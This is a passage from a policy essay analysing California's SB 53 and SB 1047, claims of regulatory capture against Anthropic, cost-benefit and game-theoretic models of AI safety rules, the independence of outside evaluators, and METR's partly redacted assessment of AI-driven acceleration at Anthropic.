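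Restrictions on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can also affect market entry. Start-ups can build on these models without depending on a large developer. Ball pointed out that the makers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use them or guarantee that users will leave the safeguards in place. Anthropic keeps its models' parameters private, so it could follow a rule that required monitoring, but a company that releases its parameters might have to stop doing so.

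Timing and technical standards change how companies compete. A grandfather clause, which excuses existing products from a new rule, favours companies that entered the market early, and a rule that takes effect immediately favours those that already have the staff to comply. A company also saves money when the official standard matches its own preferences. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California to lengthen SB 1047's deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. SB 1047 kept the 72 hours, but SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases. The longer deadline counts as a gain for Anthropic, though it also helps other developers and the request doesn't show that Anthropic caused the change.

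According to the OECD's 2019 checklist, companies may have less incentive to compete if the industry regulates itself, if they have to publish their prices, sales or costs, or if they are exempt from competition law. Amodei supports an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would need a full assessment, since its largest members might end up writing the rules for everyone else. The antitrust exemption that the leading companies want would also need one.

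Customers often gain from safety rules, such as those that require developers to publish what a model is for and what risks they found in it. They lose if a rule makes it harder to switch suppliers.

The checklist is less helpful for judging an override of other laws, which can save a company the expense of following several sets of rules and also remove the strictest of them. SB 53 has a small override, which cancels city and county rules from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Effects on reputation are even harder to value. A company that campaigns for safety rules may win cautious customers, such as banks and government departments, whether or not the rules pass. If they do pass, the company may lose some of that advantage, because publishing a safety framework is less impressive when the law requires it.

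### The exchange of August 2026

Amodei, Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker argued over these effects in public in August 2026. Baker had said on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had predicted that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Baker saw this as part of a plan in which only Anthropic and the American government would decide who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Kahn reported that Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it himself.

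In his reply on X, Amodei called it a "false choice" to say that AI must either be concentrated in a few hands through regulation or distributed widely. He wrote that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. The government tests Anthropic had recommended would be stricter for frontier models than for others. He also argued that slowing the very best models would help challengers catch up, including those that release open weights.

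He added that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. If he is right, a critic should blame a rule only for the concentration it adds.

Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He expected models to wait in long queues for approval while China adopted no such constraints. He said Amodei believed that frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Amodei's opponents believed it was "too powerful to centralize".

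Kahn mostly took Amodei's side. He granted that large restaurant chains probably find regulations easier to follow than small restaurants do, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because opening a restaurant doesn't take $100 million. There are also far fewer than 3,000 frontier developers, so losing one or two would matter much more.

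### What SB 53 and SB 1047 exempt

Anyone can check Amodei's claim about the two Californian bills, and for SB 53 it is not quite true. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers below the computing threshold have no duties under the Act, but those above it have some even if they have no revenue.

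| Duty or liability under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
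| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The duties on smaller frontier developers are light. They must publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses, most of which would appear on a product page anyway. The Act sets no civil penalty for a smaller developer that fails to publish them, although safety staff can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger. Amodei was wrong to say that SB 53 completely exempts smaller companies, though it does spare them most of the burden.

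The developers in the middle column matter because they are the most likely challengers to Anthropic. A company that can use 10²⁶ operations while earning less than $500 million is probably a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up. SB 53 places little burden on it until its revenue exceeds $500 million, when it takes on the full duties. That threshold is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue rate, if the $65 billion figure Bloomberg reported in August 2026 is correct.

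According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million to meet the objections of the bill's opponents, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Raising the figure helped companies earning between $100 million and $500 million, while dropping the audits helped the largest developers, including Anthropic.

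The duties in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that never became law, did not depend on a company's revenue. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to companies that spent more than $10 million, and a large amount of computing power, adapting such a model. A start-up with no revenue that trained a model of this size would have had the same duties as Google. Both would have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut the model down, and a yearly outside audit. If a company broke the rules and caused harm, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

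Opponents complained that the bill's thresholds could later change to cover ordinary start-ups. They were mostly mistaken, because the state agency that could change the computing threshold starting in 2027 had no power to lower the $100 million cost threshold. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says the bill did not apply to companies below the cost thresholds, apart from some whistleblower protections and duties on operators of very large computing clusters.

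The bill's text supports him. Even a small contractor working for a covered developer could not legally have stopped its employees from reporting dangers to the state. The cluster duties would have applied only to machines capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days, and small companies seldom own those. Amodei's claim is therefore nearly right for SB 1047 if "smaller" means a company that trains cheaper models, but wrong if it means a company with little revenue.

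His statement that Anthropic objected to SB 1047's lower threshold needs more qualification. In a letter of July 2024, Anthropic (2024) called safety plans like its own "a reasonable burden" for companies able to train a $100 million model, and it kept that figure in its counter-proposal. It did ask for a state agency to have the power to raise the threshold, and for a higher threshold for adapting models, set at $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. It also wanted to remove the duties on clusters and contractors, which would have spared some smaller businesses, but the final bill kept those duties. Anthropic also asked to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, which the final text omits. Anthropic buys computing power and sells models, so uniform prices could have helped or hurt it.

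Sacks's complaint about queues does not apply to either bill. SB 53 lets a developer release a model as soon as it publishes the required report. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, but the developer would have judged the danger itself and faced a lawsuit if it was wrong. The complaint applies better to a federal agency with the power to block models, which Amodei requested in June 2026. A long delay at such an agency would probably hurt a newcomer with one model to sell more than a company with several.

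Exemptions may also protect less than they appear to. Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, noted that start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance burdens. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, recommended looking at what companies experience rather than at the wording of a bill. The burden could still reach an exempt company indirectly if large customers demanded the same safety documents from every supplier. A start-up that builds on Claude would also share the cost of compliance if Anthropic raised its prices.

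### Incentives on a map

In rough terms, SB 53 costs the largest developers little if they already publish safety frameworks, and it gives them some protection from competitors that would rather not publish theirs. A company just above $500 million in revenue has the heaviest burden relative to its size. A well-funded newcomer pays little until it grows, and a start-up below the computing threshold pays nothing directly. Customers and the public receive information that developers could otherwise have withheld. Nobody has put reliable dollar figures on most of these effects, so it is clearer who gains or loses than by how much.

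Working out who gains and who pays also shows a company's incentives, not its intentions. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, so they stood to gain much the same from SB 53. If one company in that position campaigns for a bill and another opposes it, the shared incentive can't fully explain their choices.

People who doubt the regulatory capture explanation argued in 2025 that large technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to entry. The history of these bills gives that argument some support. Opponents of SB 53 won lighter duties, and in its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked for fewer requirements, including fewer on small businesses. In his August post, Amodei recalled that six months earlier most of the industry was still pushing for a federal override of all state regulation.

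The argument is useful as a starting estimate, but it is weaker for a company that asks for rules when its industry usually does not. A company can also gain from a barrier it never requested. Lobbying against rules can protect a strong position too, for instance by removing a state law that would have exposed the company's mistakes.

An account of who gains and who pays should also include Sacks and Baker, who are both investors. Rules on frontier or open-weight models could lower the value of any company they own that trains such models or builds on them.

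## Estimating the effect on public safety

The fifth step is to estimate how much safer the rule would make people and judge whether that is worth what they would give up for it.

### From a duty to a smaller risk

A rule reduces harm only if several things happen after it passes. Suppose a law requires developers to submit each new frontier model to outsiders, who test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer has to submit the model, the testers have to notice the dangerous ability, and the developer then has to remove it or keep the model off the market. Somebody who would have built a weapon with the model's help also has to fail without it. If any of these steps never happens, the law imposes costs without reducing harm.

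Some developers may not comply. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in about every eight minutes at the revenue rate Bloomberg reported in August 2026. A developer can also publish a safety framework, as the law requires, and later rewrite it without telling anyone. *Silent Revision* (2026) is an attempt to measure these undisclosed changes.

Gaming is harder to spot because the developer complies with the letter of the law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which hid the risk of the underlying mortgages.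 A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can likewise go to another if it doesn't get the result it wants.

The danger may also move elsewhere. Users might switch to a foreign or open-weight model, or a developer might train its next model just below the threshold. Sacks's warning that China would adopt no such constraints is an argument of this kind. Weighing it requires estimates of how many dangerous users would switch and how capable the alternative model would be. If the alternative is a year behind, the rule has at least delayed the danger by a year.

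Some dangers fall outside the rule. A test before public release does not cover a model that the developer uses only internally, and a test of one version may be out of date after the next update. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the evaluators examined. They also complain that rules about catastrophes miss more common harms, such as those from a faulty system for screening job applicants.

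*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends dividing each danger into representative scenarios and separating the harm that people would do without AI from the harm that AI adds. A rule about AI should get credit only for reducing the added harm.

With the steps laid out, anyone can put a number on each. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster caused by AI is 1.0 per cent, and half of that risk comes from models and uses that the rule covers. Developers responsible for 80 per cent of the covered risk comply, and the tests prevent half of the disasters that those developers' models would otherwise have caused. The fall in risk is then

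1.0% × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 percentage points

and the yearly risk drops to 0.8 per cent. The figures are invented, but writing them out shows a critic exactly which one to attack.

### Weighing the fall in risk against its cost

The net benefit of a rule in one year is

N = (p₀ − p₁)H − C − L

where p₀ is the probability of the disaster under the baseline, p₁ the probability with the rule in force, and H the harm the disaster would do, expressed in money. C is the cost of compliance, including the government's cost of enforcement. L is the loss to competition: the purchases people give up, the choices they lose, and the products nobody develops because fewer companies are trying.

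Suppose the disaster would do $500 billion of harm. Cutting its yearly probability from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent is worth 0.002 × $500 billion, or $1 billion a year. If compliance costs $200 million a year and lost competition costs another $500 million, the rule leaves the public $300 million a year better off.

The break-even fall in risk, at which the rule exactly pays for itself, is

(C + L) / H = $700 million / $500 billion = 0.14 percentage points

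The rule breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.14 percentage points, which isn't far below the assumed 0.2. If the tests prevent a quarter of the disasters instead of half, the risk falls by only 0.1 points, the benefit drops to $500 million, and the rule loses $200 million a year. If the tests work as hoped but a quarter of the prevented risk reappears in models outside the rule, the risk falls by 0.15 points and the rule gains only $50 million a year. A supporter could be right that the rule cuts the risk by a fifth, and an opponent could be right that it costs $700 million, but neither figure alone is enough to decide whether to pass it.

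Costs and benefits need the same baseline. If SB 53 mostly formalises existing practice, as Anthropic said, its compliance costs are low, but so are its benefits, because requiring developers to continue what they already do doesn't improve safety. The benefit has to come from developers that would otherwise have done less, or that would have cut back later under competitive pressure. Anthropic's case depends on how large those later cutbacks would have been.

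### Why the proposer's profit is not an extra cost

In the earlier example of a rule that drove a small company out of the market, the large company collected about $100 million more from its customers, spent $20 million on compliance and kept $80 million.

That $80 million is a transfer. It makes customers poorer and shareholders richer by the same amount, without using anything up. An analyst who counts the customers' $100 million as a loss therefore has to count the company's $80 million profit as a gain. Adding it as a further cost would count that money twice. The net loss is the $20 million of work that compliance used up, plus whatever the owners and customers of the closed company lost. For the same reason, L leaves out any extra money that customers merely hand over to the surviving companies.

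The profit is largely, but not entirely, a transfer, because a company may spend some of it on lawyers and lobbyists to win the rule. Their time is a real cost because they could have done something more useful.

People may also reasonably oppose a rule if it causes an unfair transfer. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the guidance for US federal agencies, agencies leave transfers out of the totals and describe separately who gains and who loses. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes a 2023 revision that recommended distributional weighting. These weights count a dollar for more when a poorer person has it, so a transfer from poor customers to rich shareholders lowers the total. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered a return to the 2003 version. Under either method, a critic can object to Anthropic's profit but can't add it to the harm Anthropic's customers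 have already suffered.

### When no single figure is defensible

Nobody knows the yearly probability of an AI disaster to a tenth of a percentage point, and surveys of AI researchers give a wide range at best. The harm is just as uncertain, and it greatly affects the result. At the same cost of $700 million, a rule to prevent a $5 trillion disaster would have to cut the yearly risk by only 0.014 percentage points to break even. For a $50 billion disaster, it would have to cut the risk by 1.4 points, which is more than the whole risk, so even a perfect rule would lose money. For a disaster that did only $1 billion of damage, the legal threshold for a catastrophe in California and New York, the cut would have to be 70 points. People who support a rule this expensive must therefore have in mind a disaster far worse than the legal minimum.

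Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), adapting an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, recommends break-even analysis when officials can't put a price on a benefit. They work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then ask whether it could plausibly be that large. The final decision remains political, but the politicians at least know how large a benefit they are counting on.

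It may also be easier to rank two rules than to say how much good either would do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models ways of dividing computing power between safety research and other uses. Its reference case assumes a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, and it repeats the calculation with 25 per cent. This change affected the estimated levels of risk more than the comparisons between rules. So two people who disagree strongly about the danger might still agree on which rule is better.

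Some estimates depend heavily on assumptions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) tests rules under ten sets of assumptions about how well safety research works. Setting a minimum level of safety research lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and pausing development while safety research continued lowered it by 21 to 68. The ranges overlap too much to show which rule is better. A proposer who cites the 71-point reduction should have to defend the assumptions behind it as well as the rule.

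For disasters that have never happened, *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes writing detailed scenarios and asking insurance underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The underwriters might improve with practice, but insurers usually correct their models using the claims they receive, and there are no claims for these disasters.

The formula stops working if someone sets H at infinity, as people are tempted to do with human extinction. Any rule with the slightest chance of reducing the risk is then justified at any cost. It is better to compare how much risk different rules remove for the same money, and to check whether any of them could raise the risk in some other way.

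### How competition changes the risk

Besides its cost to customers, lost competition can change p₁. Companies racing to release a model have a reason to skimp on testing, and Kalkar and colleagues say AI companies have for years treated safety measures as a hindrance to getting models to market. On the other hand, a company with competitors can lose customers when its product fails.

Competition is more likely to help prevent ordinary failures than catastrophes, because an AI developer's customers bear more of the harm from ordinary failures. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses business and will pay for a better model. An engineered epidemic would mostly kill people who had never bought anything from the developer, so the developer's customers have little reason to pay to prevent one.

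Two mathematical models examine these incentives more closely. They reach different conclusions about weak regulation.

#### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist adds more. Revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, while each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

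In the paper's simplest example, the developer and specialist have equal costs. If they split the revenue equally and no law applies, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product's total safety is 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist alone to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the level without regulation. Before the law, the specialist added 0.25 whatever it received, so any safety the developer left out was missing from the finished product. With the law, the developer can add nothing, because the specialist must then supply all 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product becomes slightly less safe.

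Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires whenever the two companies share the revenue and costs take this form. A rule backfires only if the level it requires is below what the companies would have reached anyway. The range of rules that backfire widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows.

Rules on both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles, and with an equal split each company's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. The companies could not have reached this result by agreement, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by doing less. With a law in place, the developer can rely on the specialist to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. In such a case the proposer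 profits because the rule makes its product safer, which doesn't require harming a competitor.

The result bears most directly on the popular idea of regulating the uses of AI but not the models themselves. SB 53 and Anthropic's federal proposals place duties on developers, so they don't create this particular opportunity to pass the work downstream. The theoretical model is also highly simplified, since it reduces safety to a single quantity that customers will pay for, assumes strict penalties for breaking the rules, and leaves out competition between specialists.

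#### How competition can raise spending on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition among several companies that sell similar products. One provider sells them all access to its model. The provider invests in safety first, and each company then negotiates an access fee. Next, the companies decide how much more to spend on safety and how much to sell. Accidents cost the companies money, and more safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

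Each company tops up the provider's safety work until it reaches a target. If k is the company's own safety data, u is the provider's data after allowing for how well it suits the company's product, and k* is the target, then

k = max(0, k* − u)

Competition pushes the target above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its competitors. The industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch companies, so it would make more profit if every company spent less on safety.

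The size of the effect depends on how many companies compete and how similar their products are. With five companies, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and accident costs that halve when safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas give a target about 53 per cent above the level that maximises the industry's profit. That target is still about 3 per cent below the level that is best for the companies and their customers together, even before counting any direct harm to customers from accidents.

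More competition doesn't always increase safety, however. In the same example, going from two companies to five lowers the target by about 17 per cent, because each company sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. With many companies, the provider's own investment can replace theirs and raise the total again, since one improvement to its model benefits all of them. But the provider may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of that benefit.

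Minimum safety levels never reduce total investment in this model. If the provider does less, the companies fill the gap up to their target anyway, so a weak law gives the provider no new way to shift work onto them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, the specialist fills the gap only when the law forces it to. Whether a weak rule backfires therefore depends heavily on what downstream companies would do without it, which researchers could study by observing those companies. In Tsoy's model, a very strict rule lowers profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

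Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that enforcement is perfect, that the companies are alike, and that access to AI doesn't let one company ruin the rest. His results give reason to expect competition to reduce bad advice and offensive output, but they are not evidence that it would prevent an epidemic, the purpose of most of the proposed frontier rules. An assessment of those rules should estimate p₁ twice, first assuming that the loss of a competitor eases a dangerous race, then assuming that it weakens the pressure to make reliable products.

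### Evidence that does not come from the proposer

The proposer has an incentive to supply figures that make the rule look good, and its opponents have the opposite incentive, especially when they estimate what compliance would cost them. Before relying on anyone else's figures, it is worth asking who paid for the work, who chose the people to do it, who decided what they could see, and who could stop them from publishing.

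| Source of evidence | Who pays | Who controls access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official institute | Taxpayers | The developer, unless a law compels access | Political pressure on its budget and priorities |
| Evaluator that the developer hires | The developer | The developer, by contract | It wants to be hired again |
| Evaluator that donors fund | Donors | The developer, by invitation | The developer may not invite it back |
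| University researcher | A university or grant-maker | The developer, through its terms of use | Usually sees the least |

Official institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, depend on governments rather than developers for their income. Those governments may want to promote AI or to look tough on it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting whatever body oversees evaluators from political shifts and from government limits on funding and pay.

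Commercial evaluators see more, but the developer sets the terms. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have withheld details of their models and demanded results at very short notice. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges, and disputes soon followed over what the evaluators could publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before such a review begins, so that a developer can't cut off access when the evaluators find something worrying. It also warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluators' notes could undermine the assessment.

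University researchers can often publish their findings freely, but they may have limited access to the models they study. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who can access their models and how, and researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Many can only send a model questions and read its answers, which isn't enough for many rigorous audits. People with fewer financial ties to a developer may therefore know less about its models.

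An organisation can be independent even when the people in it are not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. It proposes barring the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under review and requiring everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Kalkar and colleagues favour a stricter rule, excluding anyone who owns such shares or whose immediate family does. They also worry that evaluators and developers move in the same social circles and think alike about the risks, which disclosing shareholdings would not reveal.

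New laws deal with parts of the problem. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, by auditors financially independent of them. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state approve independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by requiring companies to pay into a fund whose administrator would choose the evaluators. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and the government still decides whether a drug is safe.

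Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest here, because they all belong to organisations that evaluate AI or advise on it, and compulsory evaluation would create work for such organisations. This is a reason for caution about how much evaluation the authors think the world needs, though not a reason to doubt the history of credit ratings and drug fees.

Different parts of the estimate need different sources. An official institute with access to a model can test whether the model would help someone make a weapon, but it has no special knowledge of how many users would move to a foreign competitor. An economist could study that without access to the model. Compliance costs are easier to estimate from companies that already run the tests than from companies fighting the bill.

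Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to return a finding of insufficient evidence when a developer withholds information they need, including by redacting parts of a report. Otherwise a company could do better by hiding a problem than by disclosing it. When evaluators return this finding, the calculation should use a range of values for the missing number. If the rule is worth having at one end of the range but not at the other, legislators know which evidence to demand before they vote.

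## Deciding how much the proposer's word is worth

Some numbers in a safety estimate will come from the proposer because nobody else has them. The sixth step is to decide how much the proposer's word should change anyone's mind.

### A warning as evidence

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new kind of AI model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. A company that would profit from a testing law then warns that the danger is serious. The value of the warning depends on how likely the company was to give it if the danger is serious, and how likely it was to give it if the danger is not. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, Bayes' theorem gives a new estimate of

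(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a statement is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 1.5, so the warning moves the legislator a little. Other speakers would move her by different amounts:

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the warning |
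|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that would profit from the law | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| A company that would warn either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 30% |
| A start-up that the law would force to withdraw its only product | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 75% |

The start-up is less likely than either company to speak up about a real danger, because it has good reason to keep quiet. But it would hardly ever invent a danger that could ruin it, which is why a statement against the speaker's interest is usually stronger evidence than one that serves it.

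Sacks's charge of fear-mongering, in its strongest form, puts Anthropic in the second row. If the company would give the same warnings whatever its researchers found, those warnings are worthless as evidence, and the legislator's estimate stays at 30 per cent rather than dropping to 5. A warning could lower her estimate only if the company were more likely to give it when the danger was absent, and hardly anyone alleges that. The charge therefore gives her a reason to look for other evidence, but not to think the danger is unreal.

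The company's silence would also have been evidence, lowering her estimate to about 10 per cent, because a company that warns with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 stays silent with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4.

The figures are hard to choose, but a reader can look at how often the company has raised false alarms, and research on sponsored studies gives some idea of how far funding can distort results. The starting estimate also matters, because someone who began at 5 per cent would reach only 27 per cent after hearing from the start-up.

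Treating several warnings as independent is also risky. If five companies, each with a ratio of 1.5, gave independent warnings, the ratios would multiply to about 7.6 and the estimate would rise to 76 per cent. If all five were repeating one test result, or had the same commercial reason to warn, their warnings together might be worth little more than a single warning.

### Talk that costs nothing

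Legislators want to know whether a danger exists and how bad it is, and a proposer can answer the second question with any number it likes. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* how much an audience can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more and wants a somewhat different outcome.

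To illustrate their argument, suppose a danger can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and legislators want the strictness of the law to match it. A company knows the true figure but wants a law 10 points stricter than the legislators do. If the legislators believed whatever it said, the company would report a danger of 50 as 60. The legislators would learn to subtract 10, the company would start adding 20, and before long the exact figures it reported would be meaningless.

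Vaguer statements can still be believable. If the company can say only that the danger is "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above it, the legislators respond with the middle of each range, a strictness of 15 or 65. A company that sees a danger of exactly 30 wants a strictness of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It prefers to say "low" if it sees less danger and "high" if it sees more, so it has no reason to lie.

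The company can credibly convey more detail when its interests are closer to the legislators'. If it wants a law only 2 points stricter than they do, it can credibly distinguish five ranges, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. If it wants a law 25 or more points stricter, nothing it says is informative. The ranges are widest at the top, where a company that wants strict rules is most tempted to exaggerate, so legislators can learn more detail from its reassurances than from its warnings. The reverse holds for a company that wants lenient rules.

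The result assumes that the legislators know how far the company's wishes differ from theirs, and that both sides settle on the most informative way of talking. There is always another stable outcome, in which the legislators ignore the company and it has no reason to choose its words carefully. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist, and the theorem still holds.

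Amodei's statement that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind" is about as vague as the theory predicts from a well-informed speaker who is known to favour regulation, but an honest and uncertain forecaster would say the same thing. Pressing him for a date would not help much unless somebody could check the answer or penalise a false one. SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes lying riskier for some claims of this kind.

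### What silence reveals

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with disclosure of facts the audience can verify, which speakers can withhold but can't lie about. The audience can infer much more from silence when the facts are verifiable.

Suppose five companies have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Customers know that every company has a score, and no company can publish a false one. If all five kept quiet, customers would assume each had the average score, which is 3. The company with a 5 therefore publishes. Customers now assume that the rest average 2.5, so the companies with a 4 and a 3 publish as well. The remaining two average 1.5, so the company with a 2 also publishes. The company with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, but customers can now work out its score anyway.

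The economist Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general result about what a salesman will disclose to a buyer. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman holds back is as unfavourable as it could be, so his best response is to disclose everything that matters. She is equally suspicious of vague claims. If he says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she may conclude that it doesn't exceed it by much.

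The result depends on demanding conditions: the salesman can't misreport a fact, disclosure costs him nothing, and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. Milgrom called the last condition extreme because it means the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". If customers aren't sure that a company ran a test, its silence may mean only that it has nothing to report.

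Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a long safety report contains ten encouraging charts, it seems sensible to assume that the results left out are no better than the weakest of the ten.

In AI, "unfavourable" evidence is evidence against whatever the company wants its audience to believe, which isn't always evidence of danger. A company selling a model has a reason to hide evidence that the model is dangerous, but if the same company is campaigning for a law against dangerous models, it has a reason to hide evidence that models are safe. Readers therefore need to know a document's purpose before concluding anything from what it leaves out.

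### When opponents bring out the facts

Few legislators know enough about AI to notice what a company has left out, so they might hope its opponents will point it out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, in cases where those facts can be verified.

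They found that competition is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough. A shrewd decision-maker who knows which facts exist and what the speaker wants can learn all the facts from one interested party by assuming the worst about anything it leaves out. A naive or poorly informed one may not learn them even from several competing parties. Competition helps such a person most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a legislator would otherwise underestimate a danger, the side that wants a stricter law has a reason to produce the missing fact, and if she would overestimate it, the other side does. Competition can also make up for her lack of expertise if she is trying to serve the parties' welfare. In other cases she needs both competition and considerable scepticism.

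The debate over frontier AI often fails to meet these conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, but neither has an obvious interest in telling legislators about a weakness that both companies' safety tests share. Sacks opposes Anthropic on regulation and can attack its reasoning, but he presumably can't supply facts that only Anthropic has, such as its internal test results. One remedy is to let an outsider with different interests see the facts.

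### METR's redacted assessment

METR had that kind of access in 2026. In September, Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together, and one reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Companies like his held most of the evidence for this.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

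METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

The public could not see much of the basis for these conclusions. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

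#### Two readings of the redactions

The innocent reading is that Anthropic gave its real reason. A competitor that learned what had doubled Anthropic's pace could copy it, and if Anthropic is right that development is already too fast, that would hurt the public as well as Anthropic. Anthropic had said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

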